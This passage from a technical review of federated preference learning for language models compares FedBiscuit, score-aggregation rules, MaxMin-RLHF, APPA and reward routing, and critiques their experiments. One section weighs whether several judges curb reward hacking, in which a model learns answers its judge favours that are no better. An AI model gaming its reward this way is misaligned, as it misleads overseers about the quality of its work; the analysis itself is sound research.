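3. The selector labels each pair with whichever answer it gives the higher probability.
4. The server trains the language model on these labels with DPO.

The third step discards information, because the label is the same whether the selector gives the winning answer a 51% chance or a 99% chance. The labels therefore hide minority opinion, as majority votes by annotators do. To preserve minority opinion in proportion, the server could draw each label at random using the selector's probabilities, so that an answer with a 40% chance wins 40% of the time. *On the Client Preference of LLM Fine-tuning in Federated Learning* (2024), the first version of the same work, describes a related weakness in that the selector treats one answer as better even when the two are about equally good.

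DPO also brings back the single score that the selector avoided, and with it the inability to represent a preference cycle.

The server shows each pair to the selector in only one order. Training on both orders discourages a bias towards one position, but doesn't guarantee the same verdict when the answers swap places. Running the selector on both orders and dropping pairs with inconsistent verdicts would be an easy check.

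### How FedBiscuit groups the sites

FedBiscuit trains an odd number of selectors, three or five in the experiments, each with its own group of sites. The selectors share one base model and differ only in their LoRA adapters.

1. **Warm-up.** The server trains each selector in turn for 50 rounds of FedAvg. All start from the same model, but a different random sample of sites takes part each time, so they end up slightly different. As Kim and colleagues point out, identical selectors would have identical losses at every site, which would make the first grouping arbitrary.
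2. **Assignment.** The server sends all the selectors to all the sites. Each site measures their losses on preference pairs it has kept out of training, and joins the selector with the lowest loss.
3. **Balancing.** If one selector attracts too many sites, the server moves some to other selectors until the groups are as equal as possible. In Kim and colleagues' version, it repeatedly moves the site whose loss would rise least from the largest group to the smallest.
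4. **Training.** In each round the server samples some sites, and each trains its own group's selector. The server regroups all sites every 50 rounds for the summary task and every 100 for question answering.

Wu and colleagues balance the groups because a selector with few sites may overfit to them. Balancing also keeps a minority of sites from deciding the vote. If 53 sites split into groups of 40, 7 and 6, the two small groups could outvote the large one.

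Regrouping adds 1,113 adapter downloads to the 2,500 of ordinary training on the summary task with three selectors. It also requires a reply from every site, which is reasonable to expect from a dozen hospitals but hard to get from millions of phones.

### The changed averaging formula

With 53 sites in three groups and five sites sampled per round, a group of 18 has no participant in about 11% of rounds, and the number varies from round to round. FedBis's averaging rule, which scales up the sampled sites' total weight, copes badly with such variation. FedBiscuit instead updates selector φ by

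φ_new = (1 − Σpₘ)φ_old + Σpₘφₘ,

where φₘ is the selector returned by site m, pₘ is that site's share of all the data, and the sums cover the group's participants in that round. If two sites with 3% and 2% of the data take part, the new selector is 95% the old one. The weights always add up to 1, and a selector with no participants stays as it was.

This stability makes the selectors slower to train. On the summary task, one group's participants hold about 3% of the data in an average round, so the selector moves only 3% of the way towards their models. Sites take 30 local steps per round, but after averaging, these move the selector about as far as one step would. The 350 rounds that remain after warming up three selectors therefore amount to roughly 330 steps, compared with 1,500 for each selector during the warm-up. If the experiments followed the published formula exactly, the selectors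 did most of their learning before the grouping began.

### A vote of clusters is not a vote of people

When the server labels a pair, each selector votes and the majority decides. The winning answer isn't necessarily the one that most clients favour, although Wu and colleagues describe it that way. Suppose nine clients form three clusters of three. In the first cluster, all three prefer answer 1. In each of the other two, one client prefers answer 1 and two prefer answer 2. Five of the nine clients prefer answer 1, but answer 2 wins the vote by two clusters to one.

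Voting theorists call this the referendum paradox. *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012) gives its probability as 12.5% for three large districts of equal size, in a model where every split of votes within a district is equally likely.

Grouping by similarity limits the problem. If the same nine people are sorted by their opinion of this pair, the clusters split 3–0, 2–1 and 0–3, and answer 1 wins. The answer that most people prefer always wins when there is an odd number of equal-sized clusters and at most one is mixed. However, FedBiscuit sorts sites by their average loss over many pairs. People who agree about most things may share a cluster but disagree about this pair, so the paradox can still occur.

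The selectors also give people unequal weight. Balancing equalises the number of sites in each cluster, but the averaging formula weights each site by how much data it has. In the summary benchmark, one annotator made 14% of all the judgements. If that annotator's cluster holds a third of the data, they have about 42% of the weight in one of the three votes.

Even when the vote matches the majority, a minority that consistently disagrees has no influence on the result. A group of sites with 30% of the opinion may control one of the three selectors and be outvoted two to one on every contested pair.

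### Whether several judges are harder to game

Wu and colleagues also use several selectors to reduce *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to give answers that the judge prefers but that are no better. An answer that exploits a flaw in one selector still needs at least one other selector's vote. If each selector had an independent 10% chance of being fooled, the majority would be fooled 2.8% of the time with three selectors and 0.9% with five.

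The selectors are unlikely to be independent because they share a base model, an instruction and, during warm-up, the same population of sites. If they all overrate confident or well-formatted answers, their votes will share that bias. Wu and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues, which concludes that groups of reward models reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

The direct evidence comes from the 2024 version, which tested how well each selector picked the best of several summaries. With a single selector, trained centrally or with FedBis, the quality of the chosen summaries rose and then fell during training. With FedBiscuit, it was still rising when training ended after 500 rounds. The paper attributes the fall to reward hacking, but the language model was not trained against the selector in this test, so the fall looks more like ordinary overfitting of the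 selector. FedBiscuit also divides its training among several selectors. With three, each has had as many site visits after 500 rounds as FedBis's selector has after 167, so FedBiscuit's decline might come later.

This design also gives the language model less opportunity to exploit the selectors than reinforcement learning does. The model generates its answers once, before DPO begins, so it cannot keep testing new ones against the selectors.

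### Two benchmarks

Wu and colleagues built two federated datasets from public ones.

| | Summaries | Question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the preferences | Paid annotators comparing summaries of Reddit posts | Reddit votes on answers (Stanford Human Preferences) |
| Sites | 53 real annotators | 200 simulated sites |
| Pairs | 92,858 | 260,814 |
| Pairs per site | 1 to 12,985 | 260 to 4,393 |
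| How sites differ | By annotator | By mix of 18 Reddit topics |

Neither is a strong test of preference heterogeneity. The 53 annotators were real people, but they met from time to time to agree on standards. The 200 sites differ in topic, and no site represents a person or group with its own tastes. One selector can fit both a cooking site and a physics site without contradiction.

AI models scored the outputs. A judge model called Auto-J compared 6,553 generated summaries with human-written ones, and the win rate is the share of comparisons in which it favoured the generated summary. For question answering, GPT-4 Turbo compared answers to 805 instructions with GPT-4's answers, correcting for length. These win rates measure quality as judged by AI, and cannot show which annotators at the sites, if any, the models satisfied.

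### Results on summaries

Wu and colleagues trained two language models, Gemma-2B and LLaMA-2-7B, with selectors of three sizes.

| Selector | Method | Gemma-2B win rate | LLaMA-2-7B win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No preference training | 67.27% | 76.79% |
| None | FedAvg | 28.66% | 28.23% |
| None | Federated DPO | 49.03% | 77.02% |
| Qwen-2, 0.5B | FedBis | 86.69% | 89.63% |
| Qwen-2, 0.5B | FedBiscuit, 3 selectors | 78.45% | 83.29% |
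| Qwen-2, 0.5B | FedBiscuit, 5 selectors | 73.97% | 82.04% |
| Gemma, 2B | FedBis | 77.34% | 86.22% |
| Gemma, 2B | FedBiscuit, 3 selectors | 83.81% | 91.32% |
| Gemma, 2B | FedBiscuit, 5 selectors | 83.12% | 89.93% |
| LLaMA-2, 7B | FedBis | 82.56% | 91.87% |
| LLaMA-2, 7B | FedBiscuit, 3 selectors | 81.90% | 90.84% |
| LLaMA-2, 7B | FedBiscuit, 5 selectors | 79.31% | 90.54% |

Every version of the method beat the untrained models. The paper's text states that all the baselines fell at least 20% below the untrained models, but its table contradicts this. Federated DPO, in which sites train the language model itself, scored 18 points below the untrained model on Gemma-2B and matched it on LLaMA-2-7B.

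The comparison with federated DPO doesn't isolate the benefit of a shared selector. Federated DPO learned from the annotators' pairs, whose summaries came from other sources, while FedBis used the model's own answers. Wu and colleagues suggest that this difference explains federated DPO's poor results. If so, much of FedBis's lead may come from using the model's own answers, and a centrally trained selector might have done just as well.

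Grouping helped with the Gemma selector and hurt with the other two. Wu and colleagues think FedBis did well because the annotators had agreed standards, which left little disagreement for grouping to resolve. The grouped selectors probably also got too little training. All methods had 500 rounds including warm-up, so each of three selectors got a third of the site visits that FedBis's single selector got, and each of five got a fifth. Consistent with this, five selectors did worse than three in every comparison. Too little training doesn't explain the Gemma selector's results, though, and without repeated training runs it is hard to tell whether those reflect a real benefit or an unlucky FedBis run.

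Larger selectors did not reliably produce better results. Gemma-2B did best with the smallest one, and replacing it with a Qwen-2 model three times the size lowered FedBis's win rate from 86.69% to 82.45%. The win rate doesn't measure how accurately a selector predicts the annotators' choices, so a larger model might still be better at that.

The 2024 version did measure agreement with human labels. A centrally trained selector agreed on 73.10% of pairs, FedBis on 70.44% and FedBiscuit on 70.52%. Federated training therefore lowered agreement by almost three percentage points, and grouping recovered hardly any of that loss. In the same experiment, the methods ranked differently by the language model's win rate with the AI judge, which was 80.65% for FedBiscuit, 78.89% for central training and 71.35% for FedBis.

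### Results on question answering

On question answering, Gemma-2B won 2.40% of comparisons with GPT-4 when untrained and 4.58% at best, with FedBis. LLaMA-2-7B won 4.80% when untrained and 5.63% at best, with three-selector FedBiscuit. Wu and colleagues conclude that FedBiscuit is the better method for this task, but the evidence is thin. Across two language models and three sets of server prompts, FedBis and three-selector FedBiscuit each scored higher in three of the six cases. On LLaMA-2-7B, FedBis's best score was 5.25%, and the gap of 0.38 points is about the size of the stated uncertainty in either score.

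The choice of server prompts mattered about as much as the choice of method. With FedBis, Gemma-2B scored 3.85% when the server used Reddit questions with two answers each, and 4.58% when it used prompts from a safety dataset. A developer who adopts this design should therefore choose the server's prompts as carefully as they group the sites.

### A test with opposed standards

*Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (Koo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test of FedBiscuit. Half the sites held only HH-RLHF pairs labelled for helpfulness, and the other half only pairs labelled for harmlessness. GPT-4o compared the resulting models with a fixed baseline.

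With ten sites and a Qwen-2 model, FedBiscuit won 48.9% of comparisons on helpfulness and 75.1% on harmlessness. Federated DPO won 48.1% and 77.3%, so grouping and voting gave no clear advantage. Both methods made the model safer without making it more helpful. Kim and colleagues also found that FedBiscuit was a worse starting point than plain FedAvg for reward models that each site then adapts for its own use.

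Koo and colleagues then varied the share of sites with helpfulness labels. When it rose from 20% to 80%, FedBiscuit's win rate on helpfulness rose from 44.2% to 51.2%, and its win rate on harmlessness fell from 78.2% to 70.2%. If the two kinds of site had given opposite labels to the same pairs, these win rates should have changed much more under a majority vote. The small change suggests that their labels seldom conflicted directly, even though the sites applied different standards.

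## Scoring answers at each site and combining the scores

Unlike a vote, a score records how much a judge favours an answer, so the server can weigh a large gain for one pool against a small loss for another. In the score-sharing design, the server keeps the language model and does all of its training.

1. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts.
2. The server sends the prompts and answers to every site.
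3. Each site scores the answers with its own reward model and returns only the scores.
4. The server combines the scores for each answer into one reward and updates the policy by reinforcement learning.

The sites never train or store the large model, and their reward models can differ in size and architecture. But they have to score answers and return the scores at every training step, so one slow hospital can delay the whole run. The formula the server uses in step 4 also determines whose preferences the policy learns.

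### From the worst-served pool to the best-served

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, propose a family of formulas controlled by one number, α. If N pools give an answer the scores r₁ to r_N, the combined score is

(1/α) log((1/N) Σ exp(αrᵢ)).

As α approaches zero, the combined score approaches the ordinary average. Very negative values of α bring it close to the lowest score, and very positive values bring it close to the highest. Suppose three pools score answer A at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and all three score answer B at 0.5.

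| α | Combined score for A | Combined score for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum (−∞) | 0.100 | 0.5 | B |
| −2 | 0.464 | 0.5 | B |
| −1 | 0.533 | 0.5 | A |
| 0 (average) | 0.600 | 0.5 | A |
| 2 | 0.702 | 0.5 | A |
| Maximum (∞) | 0.900 | 0.5 | A |

The winner changes at an α of about −1.5. No amount of preference data can show whether α should be above or below that value, because α expresses how much the developer cares about the worst-served pool. The effect of α also depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score changes the ranking in the same way as doubling α, so a value that has a mild effect when scores range from 0 to 1 has a severe effect when they range from −10 to 10.

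Park and colleagues justify the family by six requirements from the theory of social choice:

- *Monotonicity*: raising one pool's score, with the others unchanged, raises the combined score.
- *Symmetry*: it makes no difference which pool gave which score.
- *Continuity*: a tiny change in a score cannot make the result jump.
- *Independence of unconcerned agents*: a pool that scores two answers equally has no effect on which of them wins.
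- *Translation independence*: adding the same amount to all scores leaves the choice unchanged.
- *The Pigou–Dalton principle*: moving benefit from a better-served pool to a worse-served one, without reversing their order, does not make the result worse.

The last requirement fails when α is positive. At α = 2, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 combine to 0.645 and two scores of 0.5 combine to 0.5, so the formula ranks the unequal outcome higher. A developer who wants to meet all six requirements needs an α of zero or below. The minimum also breaks monotonicity, because the combined score doesn't rise unless the worst-served pool's score does.

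Park and colleagues tried five values of α on summaries of Reddit posts, combining separate rewards for accuracy, coverage and coherence. They published only sample outputs, which are too few to show how α changes a trained model.

### Training for the worst-served group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, aim to maximize the lowest group score, citing the egalitarian rule that a society should make its worst-off member as well off as possible. To form the groups, they assign each annotator to the reward model that best explains that annotator's choices, retrain each model on its own annotators' labels, and repeat until the groups stop changing. This sorting requires everyone's labels in one place, but it is unnecessary when sites already correspond to pools. At each training step, the algorithm finds the group whose reward model gives the current policy the lowest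 average score and updates the policy to raise that score.

The minimum here is taken over the groups' average scores, not separately for each answer. Suppose two groups score the answers to two prompts, the first group at 0.9 and 0.1 and the second at 0.1 and 0.9. The lowest score for each answer is 0.1, but both groups average 0.5, so they are served equally well. Using averages lets each group get answers it prefers on different prompts, while using the lowest score for each answer pushes every answer towards a compromise.

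Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method on Tulu2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, using GPT-4 to simulate annotators with opposed tastes. They compared it with ordinary RLHF on mixes in which one group outnumbered the other. These are win rates against the untrained model, averaged over their three pairs of groups:

| Training | First group (majority) | Second group (minority) |
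|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 56.6% | 57.2% |
| One reward model, equal groups | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| One reward model, 2 to 1 | 56.3% | 48.2% |
| One reward model, 6 to 1 | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| One reward model, 10 to 1 | 55.0% | 45.4% |

With a single reward model, training made answers worse on average for minorities outnumbered two to one or more, although one of the three minorities still gained slightly at two to one. MaxMin-RLHF avoided this with no visible loss for the other group. However, its reward models came from an equal mix of annotators, so the fair comparison is with the second row, where the minority's advantage is about four points. Each underlying win rate is based on 50 instructions and has a standard error of about seven points, so the size of the benefit is uncertain, although its direction is the same for all three pairs of groups.

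A second experiment used GPT-2 to write film reviews, with 80% of annotators preferring positive reviews and 20% preferring short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced long positive reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced short positive ones. This is an easy case because a review can be both positive and short.

*MPO* (2025) argues that MaxMin-RLHF takes a lot of computation, because it needs several reward models as well as reinforcement learning, and that balancing competing objectives makes training unstable. Score-sharing divides the reward models' computation among the sites, but it doesn't remove the instability.

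### Scores on different scales

All these formulas assume that a score of 0.5 means the same thing in every pool. Bradley–Terry reward models don't guarantee this, because adding a constant to every score changes none of their predictions. If a hospital's scores happen to centre on −3 and a contractor's on 2, the minimum rule will nearly always return the hospital's score, and the hospital will control the training even if the policy serves it well. Translation independence doesn't help, since it covers only a shift that all pools share. The average rule is safer here because a site's constant is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it doesn't change the differences between their scores.

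Averaging still gives more influence to a pool that chooses consistently, because its score differences are larger than those of a divided pool. In the earlier example of three pools, where pool A almost always preferred answer 1, averaging separately trained reward models gave that answer a 64.7% chance, compared with 46.3% for pooled training.

Both results belong to Park and colleagues' family if each pool's score for an answer is the logarithm of the share of judgements it won. Exponentiating the combined scores and rescaling them to add up to 100% then gives answer 1

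- 46.3% at α = 1, the same as pooled training;
- 64.7% at α = 0, the same as averaging the reward models;
- 95% under the minimum rule.

Pool A's near-unanimous rejection of answer 2 works almost as a veto under the minimum rule. On this scale, α = 1 treats every judgement equally, and it lies on the side of the family that favours the best-served pool. So α has no fixed moral meaning until the developer says what the scores measure.

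A common remedy is for each site to subtract its average score and divide by the standard deviation, so that all sites' scores centre on 0 with a similar spread. But this stretches the scores of a nearly indifferent pool until they count as much as those of a pool with strong preferences. The scores also depend on which answers the site used to calculate the average, so a hospital whose training data contain only excellent answers will score an ordinary one far below zero. Park and colleagues mention another option, Nash's bargaining rule, which multiplies the pools' gains over the lowest score each could get. The winner doesn't depend on any site's zero point or unit, but the product is zero for any answer that gives some pool its lowest score.

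### A predictor that stands in for each group

In the main experiments on combining scores, every site uses the same formula, which gives results between 0 and 1, so the scales are compatible. These experiments use opinion surveys instead of preference pairs. *PluralLLM* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) trained a model to predict how a group will answer a multiple-choice question. Each site held one group's results from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes Surveys. Alpaca-7B, an existing language model, converted each question and answer option into a list of numbers, and the label was the share of the group that chose the option.

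In each training step, a site splits its questions at random into examples and targets. A small transformer reads the examples with their labels and predicts the labels of the targets. The server uses FedAvg to combine the sites' versions of the transformer, weighted by the amount of data, into one shared model with no weights reserved for any group. To get predictions for Nigeria, a site gives the model a few questions with Nigerian answers, followed by the new question. This also works for groups that took no part in training, which Srewa and colleagues tested by training on 60% of the groups and evaluating on the other 40%.

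They report that federated training converged 46% faster than central training, in 634 rounds instead of 1,180 passes through the data. But each round included six local passes, so each site made 3,804 passes, more than three times as many as central training needed. The federated version's predictions were also about 4% better on the unseen groups, which the extra training may explain too. Federated training required fewer exchanges with the server than a design that communicates after every pass, but it did not save computation.

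### APPA's moving weights

*APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) uses this predictor as every site's reward model. The policy reads a survey question and estimates what share of "a typical group" would choose each option. Each site scores the policy by how close its estimates are to the shares predicted for that site's own group.

The policy receives no information about which group it is answering for, so it has to give one estimate for all of them. Suppose a question has two options, three groups choose the first at rates of 90%, 80% and 10%, and each group's score is 1 minus the difference between the estimate and its actual rate. Maximizing the average score gives an estimate of 80%, the middle group's rate, with scores of 0.9, 1.0 and 0.3. Maximizing the minimum score gives 50%, halfway between the extremes, with scores of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.6. In this example, no single estimate can match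 both a group's opinion and the average opinion, whichever formula combines the scores.

APPA looks for a compromise between the two rules by giving more weight to groups that the policy has served badly so far. The server keeps a running average h of each group's scores and updates it at every iteration:

new h = 0.8 × old h + 0.2 × the group's latest average score.

It then gives group g the weight

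w_g = exp((1 − h_g)/T) / Σ exp((1 − h)/T),

where the sum covers all groups and T, the temperature, is 0.1. This is a softmax applied in reverse, so a low history produces a high weight. The reward for an answer is log((1/N) Σ exp(w_g r_g)). It resembles Park and colleagues' formula, but with a separate positive number for each group in place of α. Positive values lean slightly towards high scorers, so any protection for weak groups has to come from the weights.

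With histories of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the exponents are 1, 2 and 6, and the weights are 0.7%, 1.8% and 97.6%. Srewa and colleagues emphasise that every group keeps some weight, unlike under the minimum rule, but here the first two groups together have less than 3%. When histories are close, APPA behaves like the average rule. A group that trails another by 0.02 gets only 22% more weight.

A threshold switches the weights off when the groups' scores are similar. For each question, the server calculates the mean m and standard deviation s of the groups' scores, and the *fairness index* is the average over questions of

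1/(1 + (s/m)²).

If the index is at least 0.99, the server uses the plain average. The earlier version, in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025), set the threshold at 0.9. Scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 have an index of 0.913, so that version would have classed them as fair and averaged them.

The index measures how equal the groups' scores are, regardless of how high they are. Three groups that all score 0.1 have a perfect index of 1, while groups scoring 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 have an index of 0.990, even though each of them is better served. A developer who selected models by the index alone could raise it by making a model worse for every group except the worst-served.

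### What the experiments found

The December 2025 version trained one model, Gemma-2-2B, on the Pew surveys, treating each country as a site. It compared the adaptive rule with the minimum, average and maximum. When the model had to rank the options and the reward was a Borda-style score that gives more credit for correct high positions, the results were:

| Rule | Fairness index | Average score | Worst-served group |
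|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Minimum | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Average | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Maximum | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.45 |

The adaptive rule had the best average and the best index, but the average rule did better for the weakest group. The paper's discussion gives the adaptive rule's score for the weakest group as 0.61, but the paper's table lists 0.61 as the average.

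For two of the measures used when the model predicted shares, the adaptive rule probably never switched on, because the model's fairness index was already 0.98 and 0.97 before reinforcement learning, well above the threshold. Consistent with this, the adaptive and average rules led to matching results. With one of these rewards, for example, the rank correlation for the worst-served group was 0.21 under both rules, compared with 0.34 under the minimum rule. Two of the reward formulas are distances, where lower is better, so applying them as printed would make the minimum rule follow the best-served group. The 2026 version subtracts the distance from 1.

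That version covers three models and two datasets. GlobalQA has 2,554 questions from the Pew surveys, with countries as groups. OpinionQA covers Americans, grouped by characteristics such as religion, income and party. The table gives the average score followed by the worst-served group's score. The starting model had learned the most common answer to each question.

| Task, dataset and model | Starting model | Minimum | Average | APPA |
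|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares, GlobalQA, Gemma-2-2B | 0.786 / 0.779 | 0.834 / 0.808 | 0.839 / 0.812 | 0.861 / 0.843 |
| Shares, GlobalQA, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.785 / 0.781 | 0.826 / 0.801 | 0.826 / 0.802 | 0.848 / 0.834 |
| Shares, GlobalQA, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.730 / 0.724 | 0.810 / 0.786 | 0.726 / 0.706 | 0.824 / 0.809 |
| Shares, OpinionQA, Gemma-2-2B | 0.835 / 0.714 | 0.858 / 0.828 | 0.860 / 0.823 | 0.872 / 0.842 |
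| Shares, OpinionQA, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.722 / 0.601 | 0.856 / 0.811 | 0.859 / 0.824 | 0.872 / 0.841 |
| Ranking, GlobalQA, Gemma-2-2B | 0.339 / 0.329 | 0.475 / 0.420 | 0.469 / 0.359 | 0.511 / 0.461 |
| Ranking, GlobalQA, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.461 / 0.450 | 0.451 / 0.431 | 0.526 / 0.417 | 0.536 / 0.487 |
| Ranking, GlobalQA, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.360 / 0.351 | 0.422 / 0.409 | 0.416 / 0.353 | 0.442 / 0.429 |
| Ranking, OpinionQA, Gemma-2-2B | 0.471 / 0.318 | 0.500 / 0.312 | 0.518 / 0.309 | 0.503 / 0.315 |
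| Ranking, OpinionQA, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.402 / 0.253 | 0.434 / 0.294 | 0.475 / 0.270 | 0.499 / 0.285 |
| Ranking, OpinionQA, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.366 / 0.239 | 0.428 / 0.237 | 0.424 / 0.210 | 0.450 / 0.230 |

APPA did best on both measures throughout GlobalQA, but its results on OpinionQA were mixed. When Qwen3-0.6B predicted shares on OpinionQA, the minimum rule averaged 0.823 and APPA 0.780, a gap Srewa and colleagues attribute to the model's small size. In the ranking task, the worst-served group did better under the minimum rule than under APPA in two of three models, and with Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-0.6B, APPA left that group slightly worse off than before reinforcement learning. The reported improvement of up to 28% for the worst-served group comes from Gemma-2-2B's rankings on GlobalQA, where APPA reached 0.461 and the average rule 0.359. Before any training on the surveys, the model scored 0.434.

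Fairness also has trouble explaining the pattern of wins. The average rule trains directly for the average score, so other rules should seldom beat it on that measure, yet APPA did in ten of the eleven settings in the table. The clearest case is Qwen3-0.6B predicting shares on GlobalQA. At the start, its worst-served country scored only 0.006 below the average, which would give that country about 6% more weight than one with an average score. Training rescales the rewards in each batch, so APPA and the average rule should have given the policy nearly the same signal. But APPA finished at 0.824, while the average rule finished at 0.726, no better than its starting score. Luck in individual runs is a more likely cause than a 6% change in weight, and the tables don't report the spread across repeated runs.

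When models predicted shares on GlobalQA, the average rule's fairness index was 0.0300 to 0.0302 lower than the minimum rule's in eight of nine comparisons, which covered three models and three ways of measuring closeness. Separate training runs would rarely produce such similar gaps, and the paper doesn't comment on this.

The experiments used PluralLLM's predictions in place of human groups as the target in both training and testing, so no person judged any answer. If the predictor makes countries look more alike than they are, every rule will look fairer than it is. The December paper acknowledges that the Pew data may make agreement between groups relatively easy, and that multiple-choice questions are a limited test. It is still unknown how these rules would behave when clinicians and contract workers score open-ended medical advice.

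### Sending each answer to one site

The server can use only the score from the site best suited to judge an answer, instead of combining all the scores. *Replacing Parameters with Preferences* introduces a method called MoR (mixture of rewards) that does this for models that answer questions about images. Each site trains a reward model on its own preference pairs and standardises the model's scores. The sites then use FedAvg to train a *router*, a small network that takes a question, an image and an answer as input and selects a site.

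The router learns to predict which site an example came from. At site 3, the correct output is "site 3" for both the preferred and the rejected answer in every pair. The router therefore learns whose data an example resembles, which is a reasonable guide to expertise but does not test whether that site's judgement is good. This training setup is also an extreme case of the conditions that cause client drift, because each site's local data have only one correct output.

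As the policy improves, its answers look less like the sites' original data, so the server keeps adjusting the router during reinforcement learning. It makes a deliberately noisy estimate of each site's usefulness and picks the site with the highest estimate, so it sometimes tries sites whose usefulness is uncertain. It then checks whether the training objective improved. The printed formula gives the router credit when the objective falls, presumably by mistake.

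The main test used three sites, each with a different kind of question from MME-RealWorld, a multiple-choice benchmark. One site had questions about diagrams, another about text in books, maps and posters, and the third about the positions of objects. The policy was Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Method | Accuracy on the three sites' questions | Accuracy on all categories tested |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 76.40% | 62.44% |
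| Best single reward model | 65.00% | 60.13% |
| Average of the sites' scores | 62.70% | 61.11% |
| Random site for each answer | 53.86% | 49.98% |
| FedAvg on the reward models | 69.70% | 62.74% |
| Adaptive rule from December 2025 | 53.34% | 48.18% |
| MoR | 79.99% | 70.07% |
| MoR without router updates during training | 68.35% | 62.82% |
| MoR without standardised scores | 62.06% | 54.19% |

Only the full method improved on the untrained model for the sites' own questions. Standardising the scores mattered a great deal, even though the three reward models shared an architecture. The training algorithm compares several answers to the same question, and the router may send those answers to different sites. Without a common scale, an answer can rank higher because it went to a site whose reward model tends to give higher scores.

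MoR's lead was smaller in other tests. When the three reward models had different architectures, MoR averaged 77.87% and the best single reward model averaged 76.11%, though the single model did better on one site's questions. When the training questions and the sites' data came from different sources, the December 2025 adaptive rule did slightly better than MoR. The paper suggests that consulting every site helped. The same rule's very poor result in the main test is odd, and makes the size of MoR's advantage there less convincing.

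Routing suits these sites because they differed in what they knew and their questions had correct answers. A question about an X-ray, for example, should go to the hospital. But routing doesn't produce a compromise between pools that disagree about the same kind of question. If two clinics had similar patients but opposite views on how bluntly to deliver bad news, their data would look alike. The router would have little basis for choosing between them, and the clinic it chose would determine the reward alone.

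Having only one site score each answer also saves computation, because the other sites don't have to run their reward models. It reduces traffic less than might be expected, because the server still has to send each image to the chosen site, and in these experiments that could take more data than exchanging LoRA adapters.

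## One shared reward model, adjusted for each pool

Two clinics that disagree about how bluntly to deliver bad news don't have to settle on one answer if each has its own reward model. But a clinic with a few hundred preference pairs can't train a good one alone. A common solution is for the sites to first train a shared reward model with FedAvg. Each site then fine-tunes its copy on its own pairs and sends nothing back. The shared model can be wrong about contested questions as long as it is easy to adjust.

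### Four groups with opposed tastes

Kim and colleagues tested this design on the 40 simulated users described earlier. For each prompt, GPT-4o-mini wrote two answers that differed either in level (elementary or PhD) or in humour. The users were split into four groups of ten, one for each combination of tastes. The researchers trained three kinds of starting model with the same number of updates, equivalent to 200 rounds, and then fine-tuned a copy for each user.

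| Starting model | Accuracy before fine-tuning | After 10 local steps |
|---|---|---|
| One model, FedAvg | 50.40% | 93.45% |
| One model, pooled data | 50.45% | 52.15% |
| A separate model for each true group | 92.20% | 91.45% |

No shared model could do much better than 50.40% with groups that contradict each other, so FedAvg may have learned something despite that score. Its accuracy was about 20% for the group that liked elementary, serious answers and about 80% for the group with exactly the opposite tastes.

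In the third row, the single model did slightly better after ten steps than the separate group models, even though the researchers knew the true groups, which a real developer would not. The single model had learned from four times as many users as each group's model. The result is surprising because methods such as FedBiscuit group similar sites on the assumption that a site gains from a model that never learned from people who disagree with it.

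### What averaging keeps and what it cancels

Kim and colleagues explain the result by dividing the task in two. Each user's model has to detect what distinguishes the answers, such as how technical they are, and learn which kind of answer the user prefers. Averaging the models preserves the ability to detect these differences, because every user's model needs it, but cancels out the users' individual preferences.

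A model with two numbers, a and b, shows how this can happen. The first, a, is how sensitive the model is to one answer being more technical than the other, and b is how much it favours technical answers. The more technical answer scores higher by ab. Training starts at a = 1 and b = 0, and two sites with opposite preferences each take ten gradient steps of size 0.5. The site that prefers technical answers reaches a = 1.75 and b = 1.51, and the other reaches a = 1.75 and b = −1.51. The server averages these to a = 1.75 and b = 0. The new model is neutral, but it is more sensitive to the difference between answers, so a small change in b now has a larger effect.

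The same model learns nothing with one local step per round. While b is 0, changing a doesn't affect the loss, so neither site changes a, and their changes to b cancel. This fits the earlier finding that FedAvg with one local step did no better than pooled training as a starting point. Client drift distorts a compromise model, but it is useful here. When Kim and colleagues cut the learning rate tenfold, which keeps the sites' copies close together, most of FedAvg's advantage disappeared.

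### Measuring how easily a model adjusts

Kim and colleagues use two diagnostics. The *gradient quotient* measures how much a user's gradient changes after one training step. For a layer with n trained weights,

GQ = (1/n) Σ |g′ⱼ/gⱼ − 1|,

where gⱼ is the gradient for weight j before the step and g′ⱼ is the gradient after it. An entry that goes from 2.0 to 1.8 contributes 0.1. A low quotient means that successive steps keep pointing the same way, so their effects add up.

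*Headroom* estimates whether a step helps with a particular held-out pair. With m as the reward margin on that pair, g as the gradient of the user's training loss and η as the step size,

H = −η(∇m · g).

This is the predicted change in the margin after one step. If it is positive, training on the user's other pairs moves the model towards the right answer on this one.

| Measure | FedAvg | Pooled data | True groups |
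|---|---|---|---|
| Average gradient quotient | 0.10 | 1.14 | 0.86 |
| Average margin on wrongly ranked pairs | −2.34 | −15.77 | −12.39 |
| Wrongly ranked pairs with positive headroom | 96% | 62% | 60% |
| Wrongly ranked pairs corrected after 10 steps | 92% | 21% | 26% |

The margins explain much of the difference. The factor 1 − σ(m), which limits how strongly a wrongly ranked pair can influence a training update, is 0.91 at a margin of −2.34 and almost exactly 1 at −15.77. The second pair's influence is therefore only about 10% stronger, but its margin has to move nearly seven times as far to reach zero.

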